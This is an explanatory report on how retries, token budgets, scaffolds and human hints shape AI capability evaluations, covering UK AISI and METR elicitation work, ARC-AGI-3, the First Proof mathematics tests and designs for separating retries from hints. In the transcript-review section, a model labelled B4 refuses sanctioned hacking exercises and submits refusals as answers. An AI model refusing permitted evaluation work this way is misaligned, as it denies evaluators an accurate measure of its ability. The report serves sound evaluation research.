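A simpler rule avoids most of these judgements. *HippoCamp* (2026), a benchmark for agents on personal computers, repeats a run if the output is unreadable or empty, a tool fails or time runs out, but not if the answer is wrong. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it can still give some agents extra attempts. Suppose an agent answers correctly 40% of the time, wrongly 30% of the time and not at all 30% of the time. Rerunning the empty answers once raises its expected score to 52%. That is reasonable if a software fault caused the blanks. But if the agent leaves a blank instead of guessing, it gets a second try that an agent that guesses wrong does not.

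### How software settings decide what help an agent gets

Evaluators often make these choices through software settings. In Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software, the standard agent gets one submission by default, but individual benchmarks set their own limits. UK AISI's guide to *InterCode*, a set of hacking exercises, gives a default limit of three incorrect submissions, while its guide to *GAIA*, a test of general assistants, gives a default of one submission. With these defaults, an agent whose first submission is wrong can try again on InterCode but not on GAIA.

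Two evaluations that both allow three attempts can give the agent different amounts of help after a wrong submission. According to UK AISI's reference pages, evaluators can write their own reply or have a function generate it from the agent's record and scores. The reply could be a bare verdict, a list of failed requirements or a hint.

The prompt sent to an agent that stops is just as flexible. Inspect's default message passes METR's test because the text is the same for every task. But according to UK AISI, an evaluator can replace it with a function that runs on every turn and can send any message, even to an agent that hasn't stopped.

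Defaults also differ between agents within Inspect. The standard agent doesn't retry after a refusal unless the evaluator turns retries on, while deepagent, a more elaborate agent, retries up to three times. Deepagent also has a memory tool and a planning tool, and it automatically shortens long conversations. An evaluator who switches between the two agents therefore changes several kinds of help at once.

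UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found that permitted help can fail to fix even simple faults. Nine unnamed models made ten attempts at each of 71 hacking exercises, in which the agent had to find a secret string called a *flag*. The agent could submit as many flags as it liked until it had used 2.5 million tokens or filled its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

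One model, labelled B4, did not engage with the exercise in about 30% of its attempts. Nearly all its messages in those attempts were refusals, which it typically submitted as answers. It used the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. Under METR's rule, such refusals are spurious, and a score that includes them is a poor measure of B4's hacking ability. Inspect's setting for retrying refusals would probably have missed most of them, because it retries only when a content filter stops the model, and B4 was refusing in its own words.

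Three other models kept pausing, and fewer than 75% of their messages included a tool call. Whenever a message had no tool call, the software replied with a prompt to continue. These prompts took up space in the models' context windows, and UK AISI suspects that they worsened performance. Another model gave up in a long resignation message that began, "My dearest friend, after much deep reflection and careful consideration". The newest model from each of the two developers hardly ever gave up in this way.

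The review uses METR's term "spurious failure" for faults that slightly more elicitation would remove. But UK AISI did not repair the faults and rerun the exercises, so it could not say how many more exercises the models would have solved. Doing so would also have helped test METR's categories.

### How a fixed budget hides success on long tasks

A larger budget gives the agent no information about the task, so it is among the easiest kinds of help to justify. It can also change the result a great deal. In mid-2026, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported the effects of raising the number of tokens an agent could use.

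On UK AISI's own hacking exercises, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given a budget of at least 10 million tokens, and some of those tasks took up to 50 million. On two public sets of software tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

Fixed token budgets mainly cut off long tasks. UK AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 289 hacking and software tasks. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would take, from roughly thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long task. In a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test with the 2.5-million-token cap from the transcript review would have recorded only failures.

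The cap also lowers the measured *time horizon*, a common summary of ability. UK AISI's version is the task length, in human working time, at which a model has an 80% chance of success. For the best current models on hacking exercises, it rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. The cap also made progress look slower, because newer models gained more from the larger budget than older ones. Over the past year's models, the estimated trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget.

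Extra tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, the set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that agents gain most when they can check their own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and little when feedback is weak or absent. An agent can also spend a large budget on several short attempts instead of one long one. The resulting gain is the same as a gain in pass@k, and the evaluator should report it that way.

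A budget that grows with the task avoids much of the problem. In a companion protocol, METR recommends allowing at least twice what a person would be paid to do the work. Assuming, for illustration, a wage of $100 an hour and a price of $10 per million tokens, the budget for the 20-hour attack would be $4,000. That would buy 400 million tokens, far more than the 30 million that a model needed. UK AISI now tests at several budgets, and if a score is still rising when the budget runs out, it treats that score as a lower bound.

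Limits on actions can hide ability too. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. Agents receive no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by playing. To score a level, the foundation divides the human number of moves by the agent's and squares the result. It ends a run when the agent has used five times as many moves on a level as a typical person, and argues that this hardly affects the result because finishing at that point would earn only about 4% for the level. But the levels come in a fixed order, so an agent that runs out of moves on the second never reaches the later ones, which count for more.

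### Scaffolds that contain a strategy

ARC Prize also tested scaffolds built for a particular kind of task. It hired researchers to design scaffolds around three of its public games, then tried them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a scaffold and 97.1% with one built at Duke University. On another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the scaffold.

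The first result shows that the model could read the screen and make the moves once the scaffold supplied a suitable strategy. The comparison also shows that one scaffold can help unevenly, so an average over the two games, about 49%, would describe neither. ARC Prize concludes that such scaffolds don't carry over to games their builders haven't seen. However, neither of these games was among the three it names as targets, so the 97.1% may be a case where a strategy did carry over.

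To show the danger, ARC Prize published a scaffold that scores 100% on every public game by replaying moves recorded from human players, with no contribution from the model. Most scaffolds are far less extreme, but whenever a designer writes part of the strategy into one, the model no longer has to find that part itself.

METR requires the fix for a spurious failure to work on almost all kinds of task, so a fix that works on every task in one benchmark may not qualify. Advice such as "try each button once before planning" could go into the prompt for all of ARC Prize's games but would be useless for fixing software. ARC Prize's original rule was stricter. Its official scores came from models with no tools and a five-sentence prompt that told them they were playing a game and should try to win. The best model at the launch in March 2026 scored 0.5%.

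That rule turned out to exclude much more general help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two scaffolds, neither of which contains advice about the games. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The other uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condense long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with the other. At the "low" reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%.

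The second scaffold passes METR's test easily, since a developer could use the same features for any task. If ARC Prize had published only the standard scores, it would have greatly understated what a customer could get from the model. It now reports both scores, with labels, because it regards them as measuring different things. The standard scaffold is for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions, and the second is for measuring each model with the memory its provider designed for it.

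Under ARC Prize's current testing policy, no test-taker, human or AI, should benefit from additional "information, context, strategy, or answers". The policy also limits spending to $10,000 per run. The published GPT-6 Astra results cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, so strict enforcement of the limit would have kept all of them off the leaderboard.

### Whose help the estimate should include

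The best argument for generous help is that determined users don't have to obey an evaluator's limits. They can rephrase a refused request, buy more tokens and spend weeks adapting a scaffold to one target. ARC Prize objects to specialised scaffolds because they may not work on other tasks. That is a good objection if the aim is to measure general intelligence, but it matters much less to an attacker who wants to break into one network.

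But a user can give the same help only if they have the knowledge it requires. If an evaluator who has read the solution supplies the decisive step, the score describes what the model could do for someone who already knew that step. Few attackers may know it, and nobody does when the task is an unsolved research problem.

METR's ban on task-specific hints makes sense because its companion protocol concerns AI systems that can carry out harmful work from start to finish without people holding them back. An evaluator who gives a hint is doing part of that work. The protocol leaves out other dangers, such as a model whose technical advice helps someone make a weapon. Then the person's knowledge is part of the threat, and a test without hints could miss what the person and the model can do together. The evaluator would need to choose helpers with about as much expertise as the people the test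 is meant to represent, and report the result as assisted success.

METR suggests judging help that falls between a larger budget and an outright hint by asking whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's score. A competent team could raise the budget, add memory or remove refusals without knowing how to solve the task, but it couldn't supply the key idea without already knowing it. Evaluators have to estimate the answer to METR's question when they publish, and METR recommends having another team try later to check the estimate.

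## Records of human prompting in AI research results

When a company announces that its model has proved a theorem, readers usually see one success and no control. They can judge how much people helped only from what the company published about its prompts. The best-documented case is First Proof, a series of tests in which AI systems try to prove results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published.

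### A rule against human ideas

Eleven mathematicians set the first ten problems on 5 February 2026. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) explains that each problem came from one author's own research and had a human proof of about five pages or less. The mathematicians posted the proofs in encrypted form and promised to reveal them on 13 February. Until then, anyone could try the problems with any AI system. The mathematicians wanted to learn what such systems could do "on their own, without an expert in the loop".

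The project's website set a matching standard for a solution. The AI had to produce the proof autonomously, without relying on people "for any mathematical idea or content" or for help finding the core of the problem.

Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), who entered Google DeepMind's system, pointed out in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that this standard left room for disagreement. Suppose a reviewer asks the AI to clarify a technical point, and the AI fills a gap in its proof. The reviewer has supplied no mathematics, but a non-expert would not have known which point to ask about. The standard also didn't seem to stop an expert from picking the best of several attempts, which Feng, Jung and colleagues called a "potentially huge performance advantage".

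The organisers avoided both problems in their own trials by giving public models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, one try at a question, with no follow-up or reruns, although they expected that interaction would have produced better answers. Howlett (2026) reports in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct. A nearly identical proof for problem 9 turned out to exist already.

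### Four kinds of help at OpenAI

OpenAI gave all ten First Proof problems to an internal model that it was still training. The company first estimated that six of the model's proofs were probably right, but dropped problem 2 from that count after seeing the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 20 February, lists the five proofs it still thought likely to be correct, for problems 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10.

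The same post describes four kinds of human involvement. The table shows what each could have added.

| What OpenAI's staff did | What it could add |
|---|---|
| Suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful in earlier attempts | Another attempt, and a judgement about where to look |
| Asked the model to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented | The location of a weak step |
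| Passed work between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style | Diagnostic feedback from a second model |
| Chose the best of a few attempts at some problems | Selection by a human checker |

OpenAI didn't say how often staff did each of these things or on which problems. It called the work a fast sprint and conceded that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be.

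The model was also still being trained during the test. James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who ran it, said that the model could already solve problems 9 and 10 when he first tried it, and that it solved at least three more as training went on. Of these, it solved problem 6 first and problem 4 two days later. If an attempt failed early in the week and a prompted one succeeded later, the prompt, the extra attempt and the extra training could each explain the success.

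Problems 9 and 10 were also the two that public models had solved in a single try, so the argument about human help mostly concerns the other three.

Some commentators said OpenAI had broken the rules. Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* called the human input "strictly against the rules of the project". A proof found after a mathematical suggestion would indeed not meet the website's standard. But the organisers later wrote that they had not enforced any rules about how people worked on the February problems, and they did not grade the answers. Nobody could be disqualified, so the disclosure matters for how readers should count the five proofs.

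### A prompt that named a method

*LLMs Conjecture, Prove, and Challenge* (2026), from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, quotes the message that preceded OpenAI's solution to Problem 6. The problem asks whether every graph, a network of points joined by edges, contains a fairly large set of points whose internal connections make up only a small part of the whole, in a sense defined with matrices. The message included the instruction "Try using a BSS barrier type argument" and a warning that the model would have to think hard about the setup and the induction.

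BSS stands for Joshua Batson, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava, who developed the method. A barrier argument builds an object one piece at a time while tracking a quantity that grows sharply as the object approaches a forbidden limit. If each step keeps that quantity from growing too large, the finished object stays within the limit. The prompt therefore gave a general plan for the proof, and its warning identified the hard parts.

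Anthropic argued that the hint greatly narrowed the search. It had a commercial reason to play down a rival's result, but the quoted prompt supports its claim. The hint would be useless on most other problems, so it fails METR's test of whether the same text could go into every task's prompt.

It is harder to say how much the hint contributed, because the model may have thought of the barrier method itself. OpenAI said that its staff suggested *retrying* strategies from earlier attempts. If this was one of those suggestions, the model had already thought of a barrier argument, and the staff added the judgement that it was worth another try. If a staff member thought of it first, the hint gave the model the method. The prompt would read the same in both cases, so only the earlier attempts could show who thought of it first.

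An outsider might also have guessed the method without knowing the solution. The paper named Spielman and Srivastava among the eleven mathematicians who set the problems. A specialist who saw a question about graphs and matrices from that group would probably have considered a BSS argument early on, and a model trained on the relevant literature might have done the same. If so, the hint may have saved the model only a few attempts.

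OpenAI's 20 February update also added an appendix of prompt patterns that "aim to simulate our manual interactions" with the model. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reported that the company now believed a simple prompting strategy could handle such problems. The announcement doesn't support that belief, because it gives no results from running the patterns without staff involvement.

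A standard prompt could reproduce part of what the staff did by telling the model to list the strategies it had tried, choose the most promising one and start again. The model would then make the choice itself, which is the part of the staff's help that might have required expertise. The official solutions were public by 20 February, so a convincing test of the patterns would also have needed new problems.

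### Fixed prompts at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's agent *Aletheia* is built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a proof, a verifier looks for mistakes, and a reviser corrects them. The loop continues until the verifier approves a proof or the agent reaches a preset limit. Aletheia therefore gives itself retries and diagnostic feedback. These count as part of its unaided ability because the scaffold would provide them for any user.

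For First Proof, Feng, Jung and colleagues gave Aletheia the problem statements unchanged. They then used a prompt written in advance to have Gemini 3 Deep Think check each proof and label it correct, fixable or wrong. This check rejected one answer to problem 3 and led to automatic revisions of two others. Nobody sent the system any other message, even to ask about a step they did not understand.

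Each published *Human-AI Interaction card* is a short table that lists the messages in order, shows whether a person or a model wrote each one, and links to the full prompts and outputs. The card for First Proof has four entries: the problem, Aletheia's answer, the checking prompt and the final response. It shows that Aletheia received no mathematical hint between the problem and the proof.

The card does not account for selection between answers, which Feng, Jung and colleagues disclosed separately. They ran two versions of Aletheia with different underlying models and used their own expertise to choose the answer they preferred for each problem. By most experts' judgement, the first version solved four problems, the second solved five, and the best of the two solved six, so selection added one or two problems. One of the six, problem 8, remained in doubt because two of the seven experts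 consulted thought the proof lacked necessary detail.

OpenAI and Google between them had credible proofs of eight problems, compared with three for everyone else. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* suggested that the gap could be due to better unreleased models, better scaffolds, or undisclosed human input. Google's card makes undisclosed human input unlikely for its six proofs. For problems 4 and 6, which only OpenAI solved, it remains a possible explanation.

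### Levels of autonomy

Feng, Trinh and colleagues also proposed a scale for describing results that people and AI produce together. It rates the importance of the mathematics separately from autonomy, from negligible novelty to a landmark breakthrough, so that a trivial result doesn't seem important just because it was produced fully autonomously. The table shows the levels of autonomy with the examples in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*.

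| Level | Who supplied the mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People, with minor help from AI | Aletheia sharpened a bound in a paper on decision-making algorithms |
| C, collaboration | Both, in an essential way | Aletheia outlined a strategy for proving some inequalities, and two mathematicians turned it into a rigorous proof |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI | Aletheia found a general formula for certain constants in arithmetic geometry |

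In this collaboration, the AI provided the overall plan and people carried it out, which is the reverse of the usual worry about hints. A record that only counted human contributions would understate Aletheia's importance to that paper.

The levels describe whose mathematics ended up in the paper and, by design, do not account for what would have happened otherwise. If a conversation with an AI leads a mathematician to the key idea, but the AI contributes no mathematics of its own, the result is level H even if the research would never have happened without the AI. A person's influence could go unnoticed for the same reason. Someone who tells a model at the right moment to drop one approach and return to another may change the outcome without contributing a line of the proof.

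A label on a successful result also leaves out the failures. In December 2025, the Google team ran Aletheia on 700 problems listed as open on a website that tracks the questions of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aletheia returned 212 answers that it marked as potentially correct. Experts were able to grade 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were correct only under a reading of the question that Erdős clearly hadn't intended, and the remaining 13 were meaningfully correct.

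Several of those 13 count as level A. For some of the 13, the agent only found a solution that somebody had already published. Anyone who saw only the successes and their labels would think much more highly of the agent than someone who also saw the other 687 problems. Feng, Trinh and colleagues say that successes on research problems were rare, and that several of their papers grew out of lucky results in a wider round of testing.

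### When the organisers run the test

The organisers of First Proof ran every system themselves for the second batch. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) required each entry to be a program that called publicly available models. Each program received ten problems, worked on them for up to 24 hours with no further interaction, and logged everything it wrote. The organisers owned the computers, so they could be nearly certain that nobody was sending hints.

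The study tested OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three scaffolds from academic teams on ten problems. The systems produced 39 solutions instead of 40 because of a technical fault. Thirty mathematicians refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions, and seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

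The third batch followed in October with five systems and similar rules. The table compares the three.

| | February 2026 | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | Participants | Organisers | Organisers |
| Time allowed | About a week | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Human input during the run | Allowed in practice and not verified | None | None |
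| Marking | Informal online discussion | Expert referees | Expert referees, with negative scores for wrong proofs |
| Problems solved by at least one system | No official count | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The June result of seven and Google's February result of six do not show that human help made no difference. Google and OpenAI had used unreleased models, which the June rules excluded, and had chosen among attempts. The problems also differed. In the organisers' early trials, public models had solved two of the February problems, but they solved none of the June problems in trials of up to 30 minutes each.

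The June score of seven also combines the results of four systems. To match it, a user would have to run all four and recognize which proof was right, so it is much like a pass@4 score. According to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, the best single system got six or seven problems basically right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the June and October results, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

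### How much a hint could have given away

The June report includes statements that the mathematicians who supplied each problem wrote before the test, describing what was new in their proof, what strategy it followed and how hard they had found it. Readers can use these statements, which the February argument about problem 6 lacked, to see what a short hint would have given away.

Problem 3 is about the probability that a weighted sum of random outcomes reaches its average. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov wrote that their main new idea was to notice a connection with the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture, a statement about sums of real numbers, and that the rest of the proof mattered less. A prompt naming this conjecture would have been about as short as the one naming the BSS method, and would have revealed most of what they considered original.

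But the AI systems found arguments for problem 3 that differed from the human one, so a system might not have needed that hint at all. Comparing a hint with the human proof shows how much of that proof the hint reveals, but not whether the system needed it to solve the problem.

*最严苛数学能力测试结果出炉* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of *Nature*'s coverage, reports a preliminary analysis by Johannes Schmitt, whose team built the best-performing scaffold, ProofCouncil. On some of the unsolved problems, the systems never thought of one clever step in the human proof. On others, they took the right approach but could not complete the details. A hint naming the missing step might have helped with the first kind of failure, but the second kind needed more work or a critic who could find the gaps.

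Even without human messages, AI systems can get ideas from the problem statement and the published literature. Problem 2 asked the systems to prove that a quantity equals the square root of three, so they did not have to discover the value. Its author, Richard Schwartz, had already published the solution to a closely related problem. He expected that a good graduate student who knew that paper could solve the new problem fairly quickly, and that someone who didn't might work on it for years. Three of the systems solved it, all by adapting his published proof. Evaluators count this as unaided success because any user would have access to the literature, but it is not evidence that the systems could have invented the argument.

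### Extra computing in place of extra prompts

First Proof (2026) reports that in October, with no human input, ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven, two more than ProofCouncil and OpenAI's earlier model had solved in June. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that MerLean, another academic scaffold, solved four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which used an open-weight model, none. Siege declined five problems and solved three of the five it attempted. A declined problem scored zero, while a wrong proof could score as low as −1.

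Without human involvement, the remaining differences come from the models and the scaffolds. ProofCouncil, which relied partly on GPT-6 Astra, produced two more solutions than Astra alone, but cost $1,888 compared with Astra's $36. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) shows that ProofCouncil also called models from Anthropic and Google, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of extra attempts and checking. The paper also lists GPT-6 Astra as one of the two models behind MerLean. MerLean solved three fewer problems than Astra did with a direct prompt, so a scaffold can evidently worsen a strong model's results.

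These scores are strong evidence that current systems can solve research problems of this size without an expert's hints. They don't establish what OpenAI's unfinished model could have done alone in February, because the model and the problems were different.

### Urging a model past the easy findings

Other research prompts contain no technical content. In July 2026 Anthropic announced weaknesses in cryptography that it had found with Claude Mythos Preview, using $100,000 worth of tokens. Willison (2026) quotes one of the project's prompts, which included the words "again we are not looking for low hanging fruit" and a request for genuinely hard findings.

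The prompt does not name a cipher, a method of attack or a mistake. With small changes, it could go into the instructions for almost any open-ended research project, so its wording comes close to passing METR's test. It gives far less help than the BSS prompt.

The message's timing could still have conveyed information. The word "again" implies that somebody had already made the same request. If a cryptographer sent the message after reading the model's early findings and judging them too easy, the model also received feedback on its work. If the message went out on a schedule, or to every copy of the model, it conveyed only what Anthropic wanted. The quoted line alone doesn't show which happened.

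The verdict would have mattered more here than on a problem with a definite answer. Success is clear when the task is to prove a given statement, but an agent asked to find something important may stop at a minor result because it can't tell how high the standard is. Repeatedly telling it to continue can then change what it produces, even though nobody gives it an idea. An evaluator who left out such messages might underestimate the model, but a reader should not assume that it would have kept going without them.

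The large budget could have paid for many separate approaches, and someone or something had to decide which results were worth reporting. A quoted prompt doesn't show how many approaches failed, or whether an expert chose among the rest.

### Help that comes before the first prompt

People can also contribute by deciding what to ask. In February 2026 OpenAI and a group of physicists showed that certain *gluon amplitudes*, quantities used to calculate how particles scatter, can be nonzero. Physicists had long assumed they were always zero. According to Anthropic's summary, the physicists chose the problem and identified the special conditions in which the amplitudes might be nonzero, building on earlier work. They calculated the first few cases by hand. GPT-5.2 Pro then simplified their expressions, spotted a pattern and proposed a general formula. A second version of the model, working in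 a scaffold, derived the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours.

The physicists' work greatly reduced what GPT-5.2 had to search through, though it wasn't a hint in the usual sense because it came before the model had failed at anything. A log that began with the first message to the model would not show how they narrowed the search. The result is good evidence that the model can find a pattern in difficult expressions, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would have known where to look.

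### What the proofs of late 2026 came with

The major mathematical results since August have usually come with much better evidence that they are correct than of how people and models divided the work. In August an internal version of OpenAI's Astra solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's statement that humans prepared the manuscripts with the help of the same model. The statement covers how the papers were written, but not who, if anyone, guided the search for the proofs.

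The statement also gives a cost of roughly $2,000 for the tokens needed to find the solutions. Willison took this to mean less than $2,000 for each problem, but the wording Zvi quotes could mean $2,000 for all ten. Willison also noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had tried without success, and the Erdős study shows how much that number can matter. If OpenAI's model solved one such problem in five, for example, the true cost per solution would be five times the cost of a successful run.

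*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists three later results that came with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

- In September, OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. A large swarm of agents produced the proof, and the Lean version has about 230,000 lines.
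- In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question about prime numbers. Alpöge released it as a Lean file, reportedly of about 17 million lines, with a short explanatory note.
- Also in November, Alpöge posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can break down without an outside force, with about 600,000 lines of Lean.

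Lean makes repeated attempts far more useful because a program can check each proof without an expert. It also prevents people from mistaking a persuasive but faulty argument for a proof. But the finished code doesn't show whether a model found a step alone, found it on the thousandth try or got the idea from a mathematician.

Phrases such as "working with Claude" and "heavily AI-assisted" don't show how much a person guided the AI. They could describe a mathematician who stated the problem and waited, or one who steered the work every day for months. Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, a proposal for a public forum on AI-generated mathematics, asks who has contributed what when a proof appears after hundreds or thousands of prompts. These results show what people and AI can now achieve together, but to judge how much the AI could have done alone, a reader would need the prompts, the failed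 attempts and people's reasons for stepping in.

### Rerunning the prompts

If a complete log shows only the original problem and fixed prompts, as Google's card does, readers can rule out hints sent during the run and need only ask about selection and the number of attempts. If it shows that someone suggested the key method, readers know that the success was assisted, but they can't tell whether the model would have succeeded anyway, because the log covers only the run that included the suggestion.

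*Evaluating mathematical merit* (Guo, 2026) proposes judging a paper as human research by subtracting everything that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if a person did that part by hand. What remains might be the choice of problem, a decisive observation or a new concept. By that standard, the person who suggested the BSS method would deserve credit for it only if the model couldn't have come up with it alone.

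As models improve, a suggestion that was essential in February might be unnecessary by October, so the test's result would change. This is awkward for judging a mathematician's career but suits capability evaluation, where the question is always about a particular model. Somebody has to run the test while that version of the model still exists, which is difficult if the model changes during the project, as it did at OpenAI.

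Feng, Trinh and colleagues reran some of their prompts, though for a different purpose. They gave the messages behind Aletheia's results to Gemini Deep Think, a simpler agent with the same underlying model. It solved 8 of the 13 Erdős problems that Aletheia had answered correctly, using about twice as much computing power. Given the prompts behind five research papers, it essentially reproduced Aletheia's contribution to three of them.

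This comparison favours Aletheia, because the researchers included only problems Aletheia had already solved. Aletheia might not have solved all 13 again, and Deep Think might have solved others Aletheia had missed. The method also works poorly for real conversations. In one of the collaborations, the researchers found the exchange "too messy to replicate exactly", presumably because people's messages depended on the model's earlier replies, and a different agent would have replied differently.

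The rerun gave the same human messages to a different agent. To learn what the messages contributed, the researchers would have had to run Aletheia without them.

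## Designing a test that separates retries from hints

An evaluator can find out what a message contributed by copying a failed run several times and continuing each copy with a different message. The copies have the same model, task and earlier mistakes, so any difference in their results comes from the messages or from chance.

### Five ways to continue a failed run

Suppose an agent attempts each of 100 tasks once and solves 30. The evaluator saves the 70 failed runs and gives the agent one more attempt at each failed task under each of five conditions, or *arms*. The made-up totals in the table include the 30 tasks solved on the first attempt.

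| Arm | What the agent receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh retry | The original task, without the failed work | 42 |
| Verdict | The failed work and "That was wrong. Try again." | 44 |
| Generic advice | The failed work, the verdict and tips that suit any task, such as "Check each step" | 45 |
| Diagnostic feedback | The failed work, the verdict and the error, such as a failed test | 58 |
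| Hint | Everything in the diagnostic arm and a method that works for this task | 71 |

The test needs a fresh retry because some failures are bad luck. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) took 536 failed runs by teams of agents on web tasks and allowed up to three more attempts at each. Starting again with no feedback repaired 37 runs, compared with 23 when the agents first reflected on the failed answer and 20 when they received advice from a critic.

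An agent can also succeed by luck. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 reruns failed. The five arms can be compared with each other because they all start from the same failures, but the first attempt is a poor baseline for any of them.

The generic advice controls for message length, so it should be as long as the diagnostic feedback and the hint, with general tips added to fill any gap. In the study of small models that repeat failed calls, Gumaan similarly padded a neutral reply with meaningless identifiers until it was as long as the error message. The copying effect remained, so length had not caused it.

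Adding a control that gives the agent no useful information can change a test's conclusion. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent in a simulated house an out-of-date observation. Four actions later, they ran an extra "look" command and showed the agent the current observation, which turned ten failures into successes. When they ran the same command but hid the result, eight of those ten tasks still succeeded, so most of the successes did not depend on the new information.

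All five arms need the same number of attempts and the same token budget. A cap on all tokens would leave less room for new work in the arms that reread the failed attempt, so it's better to cap newly generated tokens and report the total separately.

### Separating the verdict from the failed work

As in the Seq@K coding experiments, the agent in the verdict arm also sees its failed work. A sixth arm can isolate the verdict's effect by showing the agent that work with a message that doesn't reveal the result. If that arm solved 40 tasks, seeing the old work would have lowered the total from 42 to 40, and the verdict would have raised it from 40 to 44. Without the sixth arm, the results would show only the net gain of two tasks.

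In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, UK AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used such a message in a large experiment. They let six models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks. In one arm, the software replied "Your answer has been saved" to every submission, right or wrong. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, except on one benchmark, where it gave a partial score. Both arms had the same token budget and the same prompt to refine the answer or try another approach. A run counted as solved if any submission was correct.

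On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 9.3 points without verdicts and 25.2 with them. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, so the models could not work through a list of options. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks, the gains were 12.7 points without verdicts and 16.0 with them. On the other three benchmarks, verdicts did not significantly affect whether the models eventually succeeded. Because the effect of verdicts varied this much, an experiment on only one of these benchmarks could have been misleading.

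The example gives help only after a failure, so the help can't undo the 30 early successes. If users have no checker, the evaluator should also copy the successful runs and send the same messages to the copies, to check whether they cause failures. Xiao and colleagues ran 106 tasks with and without an immediate refresh. When the agent's observation was out of date, the refresh turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures. When the observation was already correct, those counts were two and six.

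### Making the copies match

A test may need to copy more than the conversation, because the agent may also have changed files or used a website. *AgentRewind* (2026) starts both arms of its experiment from identical copies of the failed agent's context and workspace. Both arms get the same record of the failure and the same request to work out what went wrong, but only one is told that it can return to an earlier point.

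If a system can't save its state directly, the evaluator can replay the run. Luan and colleagues recorded every response from the model and its tools. Their software then restarted the agents, checked that each request matched the record, and returned the recorded responses until the run reached the chosen point. From there, the model and tools ran live.

Replay doesn't remove all the variation. Even at temperature 0, a replayed run led to the same failure 81% of the time, compared with 68% for a complete restart. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request in the original run but rejected it during the replay because it had received too many requests.

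Evaluators should run the arms in random order, so that a service outage or an unannounced model update doesn't mostly affect one arm. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when coding agents should save their progress, randomises the order within each pair of runs. It also repeats runs because its agent software offers no way to hold the model's random choices constant.

### Fixing the hints in advance

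The evaluator should write all the hints before the first run. Someone who has watched the agent fail will tend to write a hint that addresses that failure, which mixes the hint with a diagnosis. The evaluator can't write the diagnostic feedback in advance, but can set the rule that produces it, such as "show only the first failed test and its error output".

Another person should then rate how much each hint gives away, without knowing the results. In *HintEval* (2025), a toolkit for writing and testing hints, a filter first removed the hints with the highest leakage scores. Two people then independently rated each remaining hint from 1 to 5 for how much of the answer it leaked. A language model can do a first check. *Designing and Evaluating Chain-of-Hints for Scientific Question Answering* (2025) uses a model to judge, yes or no, whether a set of hints reveals too much.

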